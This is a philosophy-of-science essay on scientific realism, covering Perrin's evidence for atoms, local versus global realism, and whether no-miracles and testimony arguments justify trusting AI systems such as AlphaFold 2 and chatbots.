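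Maddy answers that Perrin and his colleagues knew about such simplifications, and were claiming only that matter consists of particles in random motion. She also thinks the disagreement matters little to science, since van Fraassen finds no fault with the experiments. Chen and Hricko think Perrin justified belief in atoms and molecules as separate particles too small to see, but did not confirm the kinetic theory or Einstein's theory, because he used both to calculate his results. Using a theory in the calculations does not seem to rule out confirming it, however. If Einstein's formula for rotation had been badly wrong, it would probably have given a different number from the other methods, so the agreement counts in its favour. But they are right that the experiments support some parts of atomic theory much better than others, so even atomic theory can be too broad to judge as a whole.

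### Whether discarded theories count against atoms

Scientists once thought they also had strong evidence for phlogiston and the ether. Fitzpatrick reports the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush's reply that this evidence was different. Perrin's results were nothing like those of the phlogiston chemists, so the failure of their conclusions doesn't show that his were wrong. A realist can say this without calling the earlier evidence poor. The pessimist must then explain why the difference doesn't matter.

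The pessimist can say that believers in the ether and believers in molecules used the same method, since both inferred something hidden because it best explained what they saw, and that if this method has often failed, we should distrust it whatever the evidence. Roush replies that experimental and statistical methods have changed greatly in the last century, often because scientists noticed earlier failures. Fitzpatrick finds this only partly convincing, because if methods have changed that much, later scientists may reject today's methods too, and because inference to the best explanation has arguably been in use throughout.

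Fitzpatrick prefers to say that the strength of such an inference depends on what else the scientists know. Perrin had grounds for thinking that experiments had eliminated other causes, that grains behave like large molecules, and that measurements of Avogadro's number would not agree if there were no atoms. An anti-realist can challenge any of these beliefs, but Fitzpatrick does not think the failure of unrelated theories bears directly on them.

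History seems relevant to the claim about eliminating other causes. Kyle Stanford, a critic of realism, argues that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of the alternatives that their successors accepted. In *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record of science*, Magnus (2009) considers this closer to a retail argument than the pessimistic induction is, provided it targets only theories that scientists chose by elimination. Elimination works when we know the list is complete, as when one of five people in a house must be the murderer and evidence clears four of them. Perrin's account of Gouy contains the kind of statement Stanford distrusts: "no other cause of the movement could be imagined."

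Maddy replies that Perrin did not invent molecules to explain Brownian motion. He used the motion to test a theory that had already been successful for a century, and he took seriously the possibility that matter was continuous. Her reply is more convincing for Perrin's measurements than for Gouy's eliminations. Some cause nobody had thought of might have kept the grains moving, but it is much harder to imagine one that would also make the heights of the grains, the colour of the sky and the products of radioactivity all give nearly the same number.

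### Psillos's two objections

Psillos grants that the first-order evidence for molecules is strong enough to outweigh general historical reasons for doubting hidden entities. But he thinks that local arguments are incomplete in two ways.

He first objects that local arguments presuppose what he calls the realist framework. This is the view that scientists may explain what we observe by positing things we cannot observe, and that observations can confirm that such things exist. Perrin took this view for granted, so his results gave Duhem, who rejected it, no reason to accept his conclusion. Fitzpatrick agrees, but says that the no-miracles argument would not have persuaded Duhem either, because Duhem could admit that a theory was successful and still refuse to infer that its hidden entities were real. Realists therefore need a separate argument for the framework, which Psillos has tried to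 give. Within that framework, local arguments can then show which particular claims deserve belief.

Chen and Hricko deny that a local argument needs the whole framework. They say it need only assume that, in some experiments, being able to count a kind of thing is a good reason to believe it exists. They point out that scientists never managed to count particles of phlogiston or caloric. This is a useful difference between atoms and those discarded entities, but it would not have persuaded Duhem. Perrin inferred the number of molecules from the behaviour of visible grains rather than counting them one by one, and Duhem rejected inferences of that kind.

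Psillos also thinks that realists need a general defence of inference to the best explanation, and that the no-miracles argument provides one. Scientific methods depend on background theories, and the best explanation of the methods' success is that those theories are approximately true. Scientists mostly arrived at the theories by inference to the best explanation, so this kind of inference is reliable. The argument is itself an inference to the best explanation, but Psillos does not consider the circularity vicious.

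Fitzpatrick answers Psillos with a passage in which Psillos himself says that the strength of an inference to the best explanation comes from its context, including which rival explanations scientists are considering and what they already know. If so, there may be no single method with a general success rate to defend. We would do better to ask what made a particular inference a good one.

Localists still have to say what made Perrin's reasoning legitimate, and Henderson raises a dilemma about this. If they can say nothing general about it, they cannot explain why we should accept his reasoning, and if they can, localism may turn into a general theory after all. Chen and Hricko answer that there are several general criteria for believing in an entity, and that we have to decide case by case which of them apply and whether the evidence meets them. Someone can accept such criteria without knowing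 how many scientific theories meet them.

### How philosophers choose their cases

Chen and Hricko list a dozen philosophers who have used Perrin's experiments in the realism debate. The experiments are popular partly because the evidence is so good, so they are not a random sample of science. Fitzpatrick takes Achinstein to be suggesting that realists could construct similar arguments for other key parts of science. They may be able to, but the success of the argument for atoms is very little evidence that they can.

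Fine attacked this move under the name "piecemeal realism". He thought realists had turned to single cases because the no-miracles argument and the pessimistic induction had reached a stalemate. Magnus and Callender would keep the case studies but drop the general conclusion, studying atoms to learn about atoms. On this approach, Perrin's evidence is just as good even if no other theory has similar evidence.

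Critics of realism select cases as well. Maddy notes that Stanford's three main examples all come from the early history of genetics, before the field was well established. Fitzpatrick makes a similar complaint about John Worrall, who uses theory change in nineteenth-century physics to argue that we should believe only theories' claims about the structure of nature. Fitzpatrick asks why a few theories from one science should be a model for all the others. To find out how common cases like Perrin's are, a historian would have to pick theories by a rule that didn't depend on how they turned out, and Magnus and Callender doubt that anyone could list all the candidates.

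## How narrow the unit of judgement should be

Someone who gives up wholesale arguments still has to choose what to judge, such as disciplines, sub-disciplines, methods, theories or single claims. Asay's *Going Local* starts with disciplines and argues that physics, chemistry, biology and the rest should each have their own realism debate. A person could then be a realist about biology, believe only the structural claims of quantum physics, and believe only what psychology implies about observable things.

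Many familiar positions recommend believing only part of what science says but are not local in this sense. Constructive empiricists, for example, are agnostic about everything unobservable, whether in biochemistry or psychology. Asay counts their view as global because it applies the same distinction between observable and unobservable to every science.

Asay defends a local method, which is to examine each field's evidence and history before deciding whether to be a realist about it. This method need not lead to the local conclusion that realism is right for some fields and wrong for others. Someone who follows it might end up a realist about every field, in agreement with the global realist. Asay thinks this person would have reached the conclusion more honestly. They would also have given up realism about a particular field if research there had gone differently.

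### Reasons to divide science by discipline

Asay's main argument is that the sciences study very different things. Quarks, bacteria, and beliefs and desires each raise different questions about whether they exist. The meaning of realism varies too, since realists usually say that what science studies exists independently of minds, which can't be the right test for beliefs and desires. Asay compares the global realist to someone who groups morality and aesthetics together as "normativity", notices that beauty is subjective, and concludes that right and wrong are too.

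Different subject matter alone doesn't justify different verdicts, since the evidence for quarks could be as good as the evidence for bacteria. Asay's argument from disunity offers a possible reason for different verdicts because it concerns methods. Experimenters create the phenomena they need to test a hypothesis, whereas people who study fossils or rock formations have to use whatever has survived. The philosopher Derek Turner thinks this puts historical research at a disadvantage in some respects, while Carol Cleland thinks historical and experimental research are equally good. Asay doesn't take a side, but says that such questions have to be investigated and may have different answers in different fields. However, many disciplines include both kinds of research, so the example supports dividing science by method at least as much as dividing it by discipline.

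Asay also tries to block two shortcuts to a global verdict. The first is to reduce every science to physics. A realist about physics could then presumably be a realist about the other sciences too, but many philosophers deny that they all reduce to physics. The second, van Fraassen's, is to define realism and its rivals as views about the aim of science, in the sense that checkmate is the aim of chess. Asay doubts that anything as loosely organised as science has a single aim. Even if it did, knowing the aim would not tell us whether scientists had achieved it. If one community aimed at true theories, another aimed only at theories that fit the observations, and both produced the same theory, the reasons for believing it would be the same in both communities.

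The argument from hasty generalisation concerns how philosophers use history. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel described light as a wave in an elastic ether filling all space. James Clerk Maxwell later described it as a disturbance in the electromagnetic field. Physicists kept Fresnel's equations for the intensity of light but abandoned his account of what light is. Worrall's view that we should believe only theories' claims about structure rests mainly on this example.

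Asay replies that the history of medicine doesn't fit this pattern. Until the nineteenth century, many doctors blamed disease on miasma, or poisonous air. Semmelweis, Pasteur and Koch then showed that microscopic organisms cause many diseases. It is hard to find a structure that survived this change, because microscopic organisms are a different kind of thing from poisonous air. In genetics, by contrast, a claim about the nature of something unobservable may last, namely that genes are sequences of DNA or RNA.

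Worrall could reply that miasma theory was never successful enough to count, or that his view applies only to theories with equations. But either reply would narrow his conclusion, as Asay recommends. Even if Worrall is right about light, that gives us no reason to believe only the structural claims of genetics.

### Whether localism is stable

One objection is that localism will turn back into globalism. If the usual arguments for realism are good, they should work in physics, chemistry and everywhere else, so the localist will become a global realist. Asay answers that this assumes success has the same explanation in every field, which is what the localist questions. We also can't use the no-miracles argument to work out which theories are successful enough to believe, or how close to the truth they are. To find out, the global realist has to look at particular theories, as localists already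 do.

This answer works well for arguments that depend on a field's record, since records differ, but it is less convincing for other arguments. Van Fraassen's reasons for agnosticism about molecules, for example, apply equally to viruses, which are also too small to see with the unaided eye. A reply that works in chemistry should mostly work in biology too, so there is little point in repeating the discussion for each field.

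The opposite objection is that disciplines are still too broad. Organic and physical chemistry may deserve different verdicts, and so may two compounds, or two claims about one compound. Asay does not object in principle to dividing science this finely. He thinks we should apply the label "realism" at whatever level is informative, and he expects further divisions to stop mattering at some point. For example, we don't need a separate debate about realism for even numbers.

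That shows that narrow units don't harm localism, but not which unit to use. Elliott (2023), in *How and Why to Localise the Scientific Realism Debate*, considers this a gap in the case for localism. Suppose we judge biology as a whole. We then have to explain why failed theories elsewhere in biology count against a theory in genetics but failed theories in physics don't. The differences between physics and biology aren't enough to explain this, because the parts of biology differ too.

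### One theory at a time

Park (2019), in *Localism vs. Individualism for the Scientific Realism Debate*, avoids the problem by fixing the unit at a single theory. Park's individualism says we should always judge a theory by the arguments scientists give for it. Park thinks Asay's own reasons lead to this view. Caloric and molecules are as different as fields and mitochondria, although the caloric theory and the kinetic theory are both theories of heat. Methods also differ within a discipline, as when Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers disagreed about whether telescopes showed the heavens correctly. And it is hasty to conclude from a few nineteenth-century theories that no theory of light will last, even though the inference stays within optics.

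The main practical difference between the two views concerns history. Suppose someone doubts Maxwell's theory because physicists had already discarded the particle theory of light and then Fresnel's theory. Asay can accept this kind of argument as long as it stays within optics, but Park rejects it. Park appeals to what he calls a basic rule: to decide whether to accept a claim, we should evaluate the arguments for that claim and not the arguments for a different one. Philosophers of mind follow this rule, he says. They don't reject a theory of mind just because earlier ones failed. (One could also conclude that philosophers of mind should worry more about their history.)

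The rule is a bad guide when two arguments share a weakness. If a laboratory finds that a contaminated chemical ruined one experiment, it has reason to doubt every other experiment that used the same bottle, even if each report looks sound. Elliott similarly argues that if scientists argued for a current theory in much the same way as they argued for its failed predecessors, those failures are evidence that this way of arguing is unreliable.

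Park anticipates this reply. He says that localists who think the arguments for caloric resemble those for molecules would also have to think the arguments for strings resemble those for mitochondria, and would then have given up localism. That conclusion doesn't follow, because two arguments can share one weakness without sharing others. But Park is right that localists need to say when a historical argument is legitimate, and that the answer shouldn't depend on which unit they choose.

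### A local pessimistic induction

Ruhmkorff's *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* rejects the pessimistic induction for science as a whole but defends a version of it for medical research. One of his objections to the global version is that theories answering the same question exclude one another, so the failure of one can make the others more likely. Similarly, if Hercule Poirot clears five suspects, he should not conclude that nobody committed the murder.

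This helps the optimist only if the murderer is on the list. Ruhmkorff imagines an urn that held 99 white balls and one red ball, which stands for the true theory, with a 10% chance that the red ball leaked out before anyone started drawing. After 90 white balls in a row, the chance that the red ball is missing rises from 10% to 53%, and the chance that the next ball will be red rises from 0.9% to 4.7%. A series of failures can therefore make it more likely both that the next theory is true and that scientists have not thought of the true one. How pessimistic we should be depends on the original chance of a leak, which for science as a whole is as hard to find as the base rate.

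In medicine, researchers can count how many findings fail. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis followed up 45 clinical studies from 1990 to 2003, each with more than 1,000 citations. Later, more powerful studies contradicted seven of them and found less than half the claimed effect for another seven. Nobody had retested 11 of the findings, so these 14 failures made up 41% of the 34 that had been retested. For example, a 1991 study appeared to show that hormone therapy greatly reduces women's risk of coronary artery disease, but later studies found that it makes coronary outcomes worse.

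Ruhmkorff concludes that we should be less confident in the first prominent studies of a medical question. He doesn't extend this to questions that many studies have examined, or to broad theories such as the germ theory of disease. He also faults the way refuted findings are counted, because the result can depend on the order in which studies appear. If one study reports that a drug lowers cholesterol by 65% and the next reports 10%, the original finding counts as refuted, but if the 10% study appears first, its finding counts as confirmed.

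Even these 45 studies are a mixed group. Six did not assign treatments at random, and five of those failed. Of the other 39, some of which nobody had retested, nine failed. The 41% figure is therefore probably too low for studies without random assignment and too high for the rest. A narrower group resembles the case in question more closely but usually provides fewer cases to learn from, and here there are only six. If those six were a random sample of similar studies, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to over 99%, compared with about 25% to 60% for the whole retested group. Ioannidis also suspected that other researchers challenge studies without random assignment sooner, which would inflate their failure rate.

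Ruhmkorff expects people who make local pessimistic inductions to keep narrowing their focus as they look for the features that make studies unreliable. But he denies that a collection of these inductions could ever justify pessimism about all of science, because anyone who shows that some methods are unreliable has to use other scientific methods to do it, and can't consistently reject those too.

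### Grouping cases by difficulty

Park would not group cases at all, and Asay leaves open how to group them. Elliott proposes grouping cases by the method scientists used and the type of difficulty they faced. He sees historical arguments as tests of methods, so each argument should combine only cases in which scientists used the same method. The type of difficulty matters too, because a method can work for one kind of problem and fail for another. These difficulties include subject matter that is hard to reach, unfamiliar, or likely to change or react when people study it, as well as problems with the concepts involved.

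Elliott's main example is reasoning by elimination, which Kyle Stanford thinks has often failed because scientists didn't consider all the alternatives. A defender of individualism might answer that elimination works in some situations and not in others, so its general record is irrelevant. Elliott replies that Stanford's point is that scientists have been bad at telling which situation they were in. Paying close attention to the details of a case won't help if people regularly misjudge them.

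It would help to know in which types of situation scientists have judged well. Elliott thinks nineteenth-century biologists had good reason to believe that species had either always had their present form or developed from earlier ones, and that there was no third possibility. They would have found it much harder to list every process that might have changed species.

Elliott also applies Henderson's dilemma for localists to track records. People often defend a disputed piece of reasoning by showing that similar reasoning has worked before, but a realist who does this has to accept that bad records are relevant too.

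Elliott's proposal gives a better reason for grouping cases than university department boundaries do. But types of difficulty are harder to identify than disciplines. After a method fails, its defenders can always say that the problem was an unusual type, so we would need to classify the problems before finding out how the method did. The right number of types is also unclear, and very narrow types would each contain as few cases as the six studies above.

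The same approach might work for AI systems. In Magnus's test of ChatGPT, a single score for philosophy of science would have hidden the gap between the two topics, whereas separate scores for common and rare topics might have revealed it.

### The general rule inside a retail argument

All of these views face a more basic objection, the referee's worry that every good retail argument contains a wholesale one. If some set of features, F, made the evidence for atoms good enough, then F should justify belief wherever it occurs, and that is a general rule about science.

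Magnus and Callender answer by comparing this to the problem of the criterion, an old puzzle in the theory of knowledge. We seem to need a criterion to know which of our beliefs are justified, but we also seem to need examples of justified beliefs to test whether the criterion is correct. Descartes started with a criterion, clear and distinct perception. G. E. Moore started with examples, such as his belief that he had two hands, and thought any criterion had to fit them.

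Retail arguments follow Moore in starting from particular cases. We first see that Perrin's evidence justifies belief in atoms, and may later look for what it has in common with other good evidence. Even if we find a rule that describes what they share, we will believe it because it gives the right answer about atoms and other clear cases, so the argument for atoms doesn't need the rule as a premise. Nor would the rule show that most of mature science is true, since we would still have to find out how many entities have evidence as good as Perrin's.

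Still, Moore's approach is most convincing when people already agree about the example. A physicist who wonders whether the evidence for a new particle is good enough can't start from the belief that it is. She has to compare it with clearer cases, and to do that she needs some idea of which features of those cases mattered. Magnus and Callender show that a retail argument can come before any general rule, but in difficult cases people will probably rely on at least a rough rule.

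### Norton's division of labour

Magnus and Callender doubt that F is simple, and the philosopher John Norton's material theory of induction would explain why it isn't. According to the theory, particular facts about the subject, rather than a universal rule, make an inference from evidence a good one. Suppose a chemist finds that a pure sample of bismuth melts at 271°C. She can expect other pure samples to do the same, because bismuth is an element and its samples are alike in the ways that affect melting. She can infer much less about other wax from a sample of wax, because the word covers many different mixtures. Both inferences go from one sample to the rest, and it takes some chemistry to know that only the first is good.

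If Norton is right, F would mostly be facts about molecules and the behaviour of small grains, and a rule that mentioned those facts would hardly apply to genes. His theory is controversial, as Asay acknowledges. It also creates difficulties for arguments that extrapolate from the history of science, since they need something that makes past and present theories alike in the relevant way. Norton (2026) reports in *Small-r realism* that the philosopher Elay Shech looked for a common factor in scientists' methods, personal traits and styles of explanation, and found nothing constant enough.

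Optimistic extrapolations have the same problem. Moti Mizrahi took random samples of 40 theories and 40 laws and found that scientists had abandoned only 15% of the theories and 12.5% of the laws. Norton doubts that one can simply extend these percentages to all of science. Ruhmkorff adds that most of Mizrahi's sources were not mainly historical and may list current theories more fully than discarded ones.

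In his 2026 draft, Norton divides the realist's basic idea into the claim that we have the means to learn deep truths about the world and the claim that present sciences have used those means successfully. He thinks only the first can be a general philosophical doctrine, and calls it small-r realism. It says that experience can give scientific claims very strong support but never certainty, and that nothing else can give certainty either. Whether a particular science has found such support is a question for that science and its historians. Norton thinks cosmologists have it for the expansion of the universe, but nobody has it for any theory of quantum gravity.

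He compares the risk of error to that of a 20-year-old American who expects each day to survive until the next. If this person has an average lifespan, they will be right 20,318 times and wrong once. Similarly, if scientists hold very many well-supported beliefs, a few will probably be false, but we can't use a general doctrine to tell which.

Norton would also let the scientists in each field decide how literally to take its claims. When a kilogram of water boils at 100°C and normal pressure, its entropy increases by about 6.05 kilojoules per kelvin. Physicists have accepted figures like this since the nineteenth century, but they still disagree about what entropy is. Some treat it as a measure of probability or information, and others as a result of our limited control over molecules. If a realist tells us to take all mature theories literally, we still don't know which of these accounts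 of entropy to believe.

Small-r realism is modest, but it still conflicts with constructive empiricism, because constructive empiricists deny that evidence can justify belief in anything unobservable. That part of the debate remains general. Asay leaves more open than Norton does, because a localist who follows Asay could accept van Fraassen's doubts in one field and reject them in another.

Norton says past failures are at most a reason to assess the present evidence cautiously. Chemists have strong direct evidence that combustion involves oxygen, so they should not doubt it just because the phlogiston theory failed. This seems right about oxygen, but the appropriate amount of caution varies. The early medical studies that failed also had direct evidence in their favour, and a doctor reading one of them in 1995 would have benefited from knowing how often such studies fail.

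## Philosophers' arguments about AI as a source

AlphaFold 2, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. In 2020 it entered CASP, a contest in which teams try to match structures that laboratories have determined by experiment. Its median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), while the runner-up's was 2.8. AlphaFold 2's designers know how they arranged and trained the network, but nobody can translate the trained network into principles that a biologist could follow. Even so, a realist may doubt that a system could do this well without having captured something true about proteins.

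In 2024 the philosophers Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and Andre Curtis-Trudel turned this thought into a no-miracles argument for AI. They claim that it is as good as the standard argument, not that it is sound, so anyone who accepts the standard argument should accept theirs too. They admit that an anti-realist could use the same link to discredit both.

### Accuracy in place of truth

Theories and trained networks differ in ways that might block the argument. A theory makes statements, which can be true or false, whereas a network is a large collection of numbers. Rowbottom and his co-authors therefore replace approximate truth with accuracy of representation. A map can show the length of the Nile correctly or incorrectly, even though it isn't a statement. Philosophers already judge many scientific models by this standard. A simple pendulum is a rough model of the mechanism of a grandfather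 clock, and a model that adds friction and regular pushes is more accurate.

Some philosophers also think that nothing can represent anything unless somebody intends it to. Ronald Giere argued that any two things are alike in some respects, so a scientist has to choose which likenesses count. Rowbottom and his co-authors reply that a representation only has to be about its target, which doesn't require anyone's intention. According to leading theories in the philosophy of mind, brain states are about things because of their causes, structure or function. On those theories, the inner states of AlphaFold 2 could be about protein shapes.

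The remaining difference is that nobody can point to a theory inside a network. Rowbottom and his co-authors answer this with the discovery of Neptune. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet should be. He relied on Newton's law of gravitation, but also on observations, estimates of mass, a simplified model of the solar system, and the Titius–Bode law, a rule about the spacing of planets that is far from true. Such a success is due to all of these resources together, and AlphaFold 2 has resources too. It compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives, forms an early hypothesis about the structure, and refines it repeatedly within geometrical limits.

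The argument then follows the one for theories. A predictive AI system in science will probably succeed if it accurately represents its target and probably fail if it doesn't. Given how often such systems succeed, a successful one is probably accurate. The argument must include the success rate because it supplies the base rate, as in Dawid and Hartmann's version.

However, nobody knows this rate. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, points out that we have no record of the many failed attempts to train a reliable model. Nearly all published models will be successful whether or not they are accurate, so counting only those has the same problem as counting only accepted theories. This doesn't refute Rowbottom and his co-authors, who claim only that their argument does as well as the standard one. But it does mean a biologist can't yet use their argument to work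 out how far to trust AlphaFold 2.

Rowbottom and his co-authors argue that training explains how the engineers obtained a successful system, by adjusting the network until its answers were right, but not why the system succeeds. AlphaFold 2 would predict just as well if it had popped into existence on one of DeepMind's servers.

Their reply about representation is more open to dispute. As *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) describes, philosophers still disagree about whether deep networks represent their targets at all, and many think we can learn about something from a model only if the model represents it. In *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) avoid the problem by arguing for a weaker conclusion, that a successful system contains quasi-representations, which would be representations if they were also about something. Their example is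 GraphCast, which forecasts the weather worldwide. They count it as an advantage that realists and anti-realists can both accept the weaker conclusion. This makes the conclusion easier to defend, but it also means the argument settles less about what the network has captured.

### Predicting new facts or fitting old ones

Einstein's theory of gravity predicted how much the Sun would bend starlight, and observations confirmed it. The agreement would have been less impressive if he had adjusted the theory to match the observed amount. Philosophers call that kind of success accommodation and reserve "prediction" for successes that the theory was not adjusted to produce. People who work on machine learning call every output a prediction, but Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) argue in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* that most successful outputs are closer to accommodation.

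They think training selects a network for the patterns it picks up, not for its answers to individual examples. If a new example has the same patterns as the training data, a correct answer to it is still accommodation.

To illustrate this, Pizzochero and Ratti trained a small image-recognition network to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They trained it on images from one Dutch hospital, where pathologists had marked the tumours on ten tissue slides. They kept two of these slides out of training and tested the network on them, then on 34,904 images from ten slides at a second Dutch hospital, which prepares and stains tissue differently. They trained five versions of the network and averaged the results.

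They measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen image with a tumour a higher score than a randomly chosen image without one, so guessing produces .5 and a perfect network 1. The average was .98 at the training hospital and .94 at the other, where the network would rank about 94 out of 100 such pairs correctly. The share of images it would label correctly is a different figure, because it also depends on how high a score the user requires before calling something a tumour.

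A network that had learned only how tumours look with the first hospital's stain should have done much worse at the second, so this one has probably learned something about tumours, or at least something that accompanies them at both hospitals. But twenty slides are a small sample, and images from the same slide tend to resemble one another, so the thousands of images amount to far fewer independent cases. The margins of error that Pizzochero and Ratti report (.02 and .01) cover differences between training runs, not between hospitals. A third hospital with an unusual scanner could produce a larger drop.

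Pizzochero and Ratti also tried to measure how new the second hospital's images were to the network. For each image, they calculated a score from its distance to the most similar training images in the network's internal coding. A score of 0 means the image coincides with training images, and 1 means its coding has nothing in common with theirs. When they used the ten nearest training images, the median score was .11 for images the network classified correctly and .19 for those it got wrong.

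They got a similar result with ESM-2, a much larger protein model from Meta, trained on data from 2021 or earlier. They took 300 proteins added to a database in 2026, hid 15% of the amino acids in each, and asked the model to fill the gaps. Where it was correct, the median score was .17. They conclude that most successes lean strongly towards accommodation, and that the outputs most like real predictions are the most likely to be wrong.

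This score may not measure what they want, though. Training pushes the network to code tumour images alike. If it has learned what tumours have in common, it will place a tumour from a new hospital near the old ones even if the images look different to a person. A low score could therefore mean that the network generalises well rather than that the image was familiar. When Pizzochero and Ratti used the thousand nearest training images, the second hospital's images scored almost the same as unseen images from the training hospital, with medians of .19 and .18. They take this as further evidence of accommodation, but it could also mean that the score can't detect the difference between the hospitals.

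They argue from their results that Rowbottom and his co-authors face a dilemma. If only pure predictions count as success, AI systems almost never succeed, so there is almost no success for the argument to explain. If correct answers on unfamiliar data also count, training explains them, so they are not miracles.

Rowbottom and his co-authors have already answered the point about training. Training explains why the network picked up features of tumours, and those features explain why it works at the second hospital, so the two explanations are compatible. Pizzochero and Ratti's objection is stronger when it concerns what the network represents. Good results at the training hospital can't show whether the network has learned to recognise tumours or that hospital's way of staining them, and Rowbottom and his co-authors admit that it is not always obvious what a system has learned to represent.

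Both sides have reason to want tests in which researchers change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the answers stay correct. Perrin did this when he varied the size and material of his grains. Pizzochero and Ratti agree that success in such tests can strongly support a model, even if philosophers call that success accommodation.

### From proteins to every subject

If the argument works for AlphaFold 2, it supports domain-level trust, because the system's record is entirely about protein structures. It doesn't guarantee that any single predicted structure is correct, since its conclusion is only that the system's equipment is accurate overall. Equipment can also succeed despite containing errors, as when Le Verrier used a false law to find Neptune. AlphaFold 2's designers reported that it does noticeably worse on proteins with few known relatives.

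The argument is harder to extend to a general language model. Such a model's correct answers about law, chemistry and cooking might seem a miracle unless it represents the world accurately, but its target is less clear than that of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The best explanation of its success at this task is that it accurately represents how people write, including their mistakes and popular myths. As with the hospital's stain, the model may have learned about the medium that carries the information as well as about the subject. To support a conclusion about the world, the argument needs a different kind of success, such as answers that experts have marked correct.

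*New sources of inaccuracy* reports that the rate of false output varies significantly by topic. It mentions a study in which only 0.6% of the academic references ChatGPT gave were invented, far fewer than in earlier studies. But the questions in that study were about scientific topics with a broad consensus, and a low error rate on such topics is weak evidence of a low rate on obscure ones.

The argument would also need a reason to think that whatever produces correct answers in one subject also produces them in the others. This is plausible for some abilities, since a model probably uses much the same skills to understand a question about tax as one about medicine. But knowing that a certain painkiller interferes with a certain blood-pressure drug helps with very few other questions. Success in many subjects could therefore be good evidence that a model understands questions and follows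 arguments, but still leave open whether it knows the particular fact a user needs.

In a note, Pizzochero and Ratti describe an advantage that scientific theories have over machine-learning models. General relativity rests on principles that don't come from the data it explains, such as the equivalence principle, which links gravity to acceleration. These principles imply definite results in situations that nobody has observed. Machine-learning models have only very general constraints, so their predictions about new cases depend almost entirely on patterns in their training data.

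### Reasons to believe what people tell us

If the bookkeeper had been able to reach a pharmacist, she would probably have believed the answer without seeing any evidence about the two drugs. Philosophers call what we learn this way testimony, and they disagree about what entitles us to believe it. As *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) explains, anti-reductionists think a belief we get from testimony is presumptively justified, meaning that we may accept what someone says unless we have a reason to doubt it. Reductionists deny this presumption and think a hearer needs positive reasons, like those that support any other belief.

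These positive reasons can be global, such as that people are generally reliable, or local, concerning this speaker on this topic now. David Hume thought that experience gives us a global reason, because we have found that reports usually match the facts. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody has checked nearly enough reports to know this. Most of us believe that blood circulates without having investigated it, and when we do check a report, we usually rely on other testimony, such as a map or a textbook.

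Coady concluded that we are entitled to trust testimony without first establishing that it is reliable. He also argued that testimony can't be mostly unreliable. If a community's reports had no regular connection with the facts, visitors could never work out what its words meant, so they would have no grounds for thinking that its members were making reports at all.

Elizabeth Fricker agreed that we can't establish the reliability of testimony in general, but she didn't think this entitles us to presume it. A hearer can instead judge whether a particular speaker is sincere and knows about the topic, and should stay alert for signs of insincerity or ignorance. This is very close to Magnus and Callender's view of science, because on both views we can often answer the particular question but not the general one. Fricker's view also has the same limitation as a retail argument, because adults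 judge speakers by what they know about people, and she accepts that they learned much of this by simply trusting others as children.

Coady's argument doesn't seem to extend to AI. A chatbot uses words that already have meanings because people have long used them successfully, so it could be wrong about nearly everything in some subject and we would still understand each sentence. A defender of default trust could reply that most of the text a model learns from is true, so the model inherits some of the writers' reliability. This may be right, but it is a claim about training data that needs its own evidence.

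Another reason to trust people by default is that speakers usually intend to inform their listeners. Fricker (2023), in *Real and Fake Testimony*, argues that systems such as ChatGPT produce fake testimony, which imitates an intentional act of communication without being one. She leaves open how much this affects the way we can learn from it. Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, conclude more strongly that a machine's statements can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

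Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, raises a similar problem about research. Scientists can't check everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust them. Koskinen means the kind of trust that a person can betray, whereas a broken instrument can only disappoint us. Scientists may still use an instrument they don't understand if someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. But nobody understands an opaque AI system well enough to take that responsibility.

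However, a system can be reliable without anyone being responsible for it. A good thermometer, for example, stays accurate after its manufacturer goes bankrupt. Accountability mostly gives people a motive to find out how well a system works for the use they are vouching for. If a hospital takes responsibility for a program that checks drug interactions, its patients have a reason to trust the program about drug interactions, but not about anything else.

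Fricker's requirements also apply only partly to chatbots. We can ask whether a chatbot is competent on a topic, but it is hard to say what sincerity would mean for it. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) adapts accounts of trustworthy testimony without assuming that models have beliefs or intentions. It keeps the competence requirement and the idea that a good source responds to the needs of the people who depend on it. Before answering a question about painkillers, for example, a chatbot might ask what else the user takes.

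In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) propose that developers and experts agree on a competence threshold for each domain, which a system would have to meet before people widely use it as an authority there. This would give users local reasons for judging a system's competence. They add that fixed sets of questions are not enough to test competence, because a system also has to keep up when the facts change.

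### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede asks whether scientists can trust deep learning for any of the reasons they already trust other things. The simplest reason would be its track record, but he rejects the record of deep learning in general, partly because failures go uncounted and partly because even a complete record wouldn't matter much. Scientists who want to know whether a model is accurate test that model. In the terms of the testimony debate, they ignore the global reason to trust it and look for a local one.

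But he thinks that even a particular model's record is not enough by itself. Engineers can train several models that do equally well on the test data but behave very differently in use. A network that recognised tumours and one that recognised a hospital's way of staining them might both have scored well there. Some fields also have so many kinds of unusual event that any test will miss most of them. Without being able to see what a model has learned, nobody can tell in advance where it will fail.

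We trust some instruments because a physical process links them to what they measure. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation sets off an electrical discharge in a gas. Because of this link, people can trust such an instrument without understanding it, once they have found the conditions in which it works. Galileo trusted telescopes before anyone had an adequate theory of lenses. Computer simulations have no such link, but scientists can justify the equations and the methods for solving them. A deep-learning model has neither basis for trust, because it doesn't interact physically with the proteins or tumours it describes and nobody knows what principles its calculations follow.

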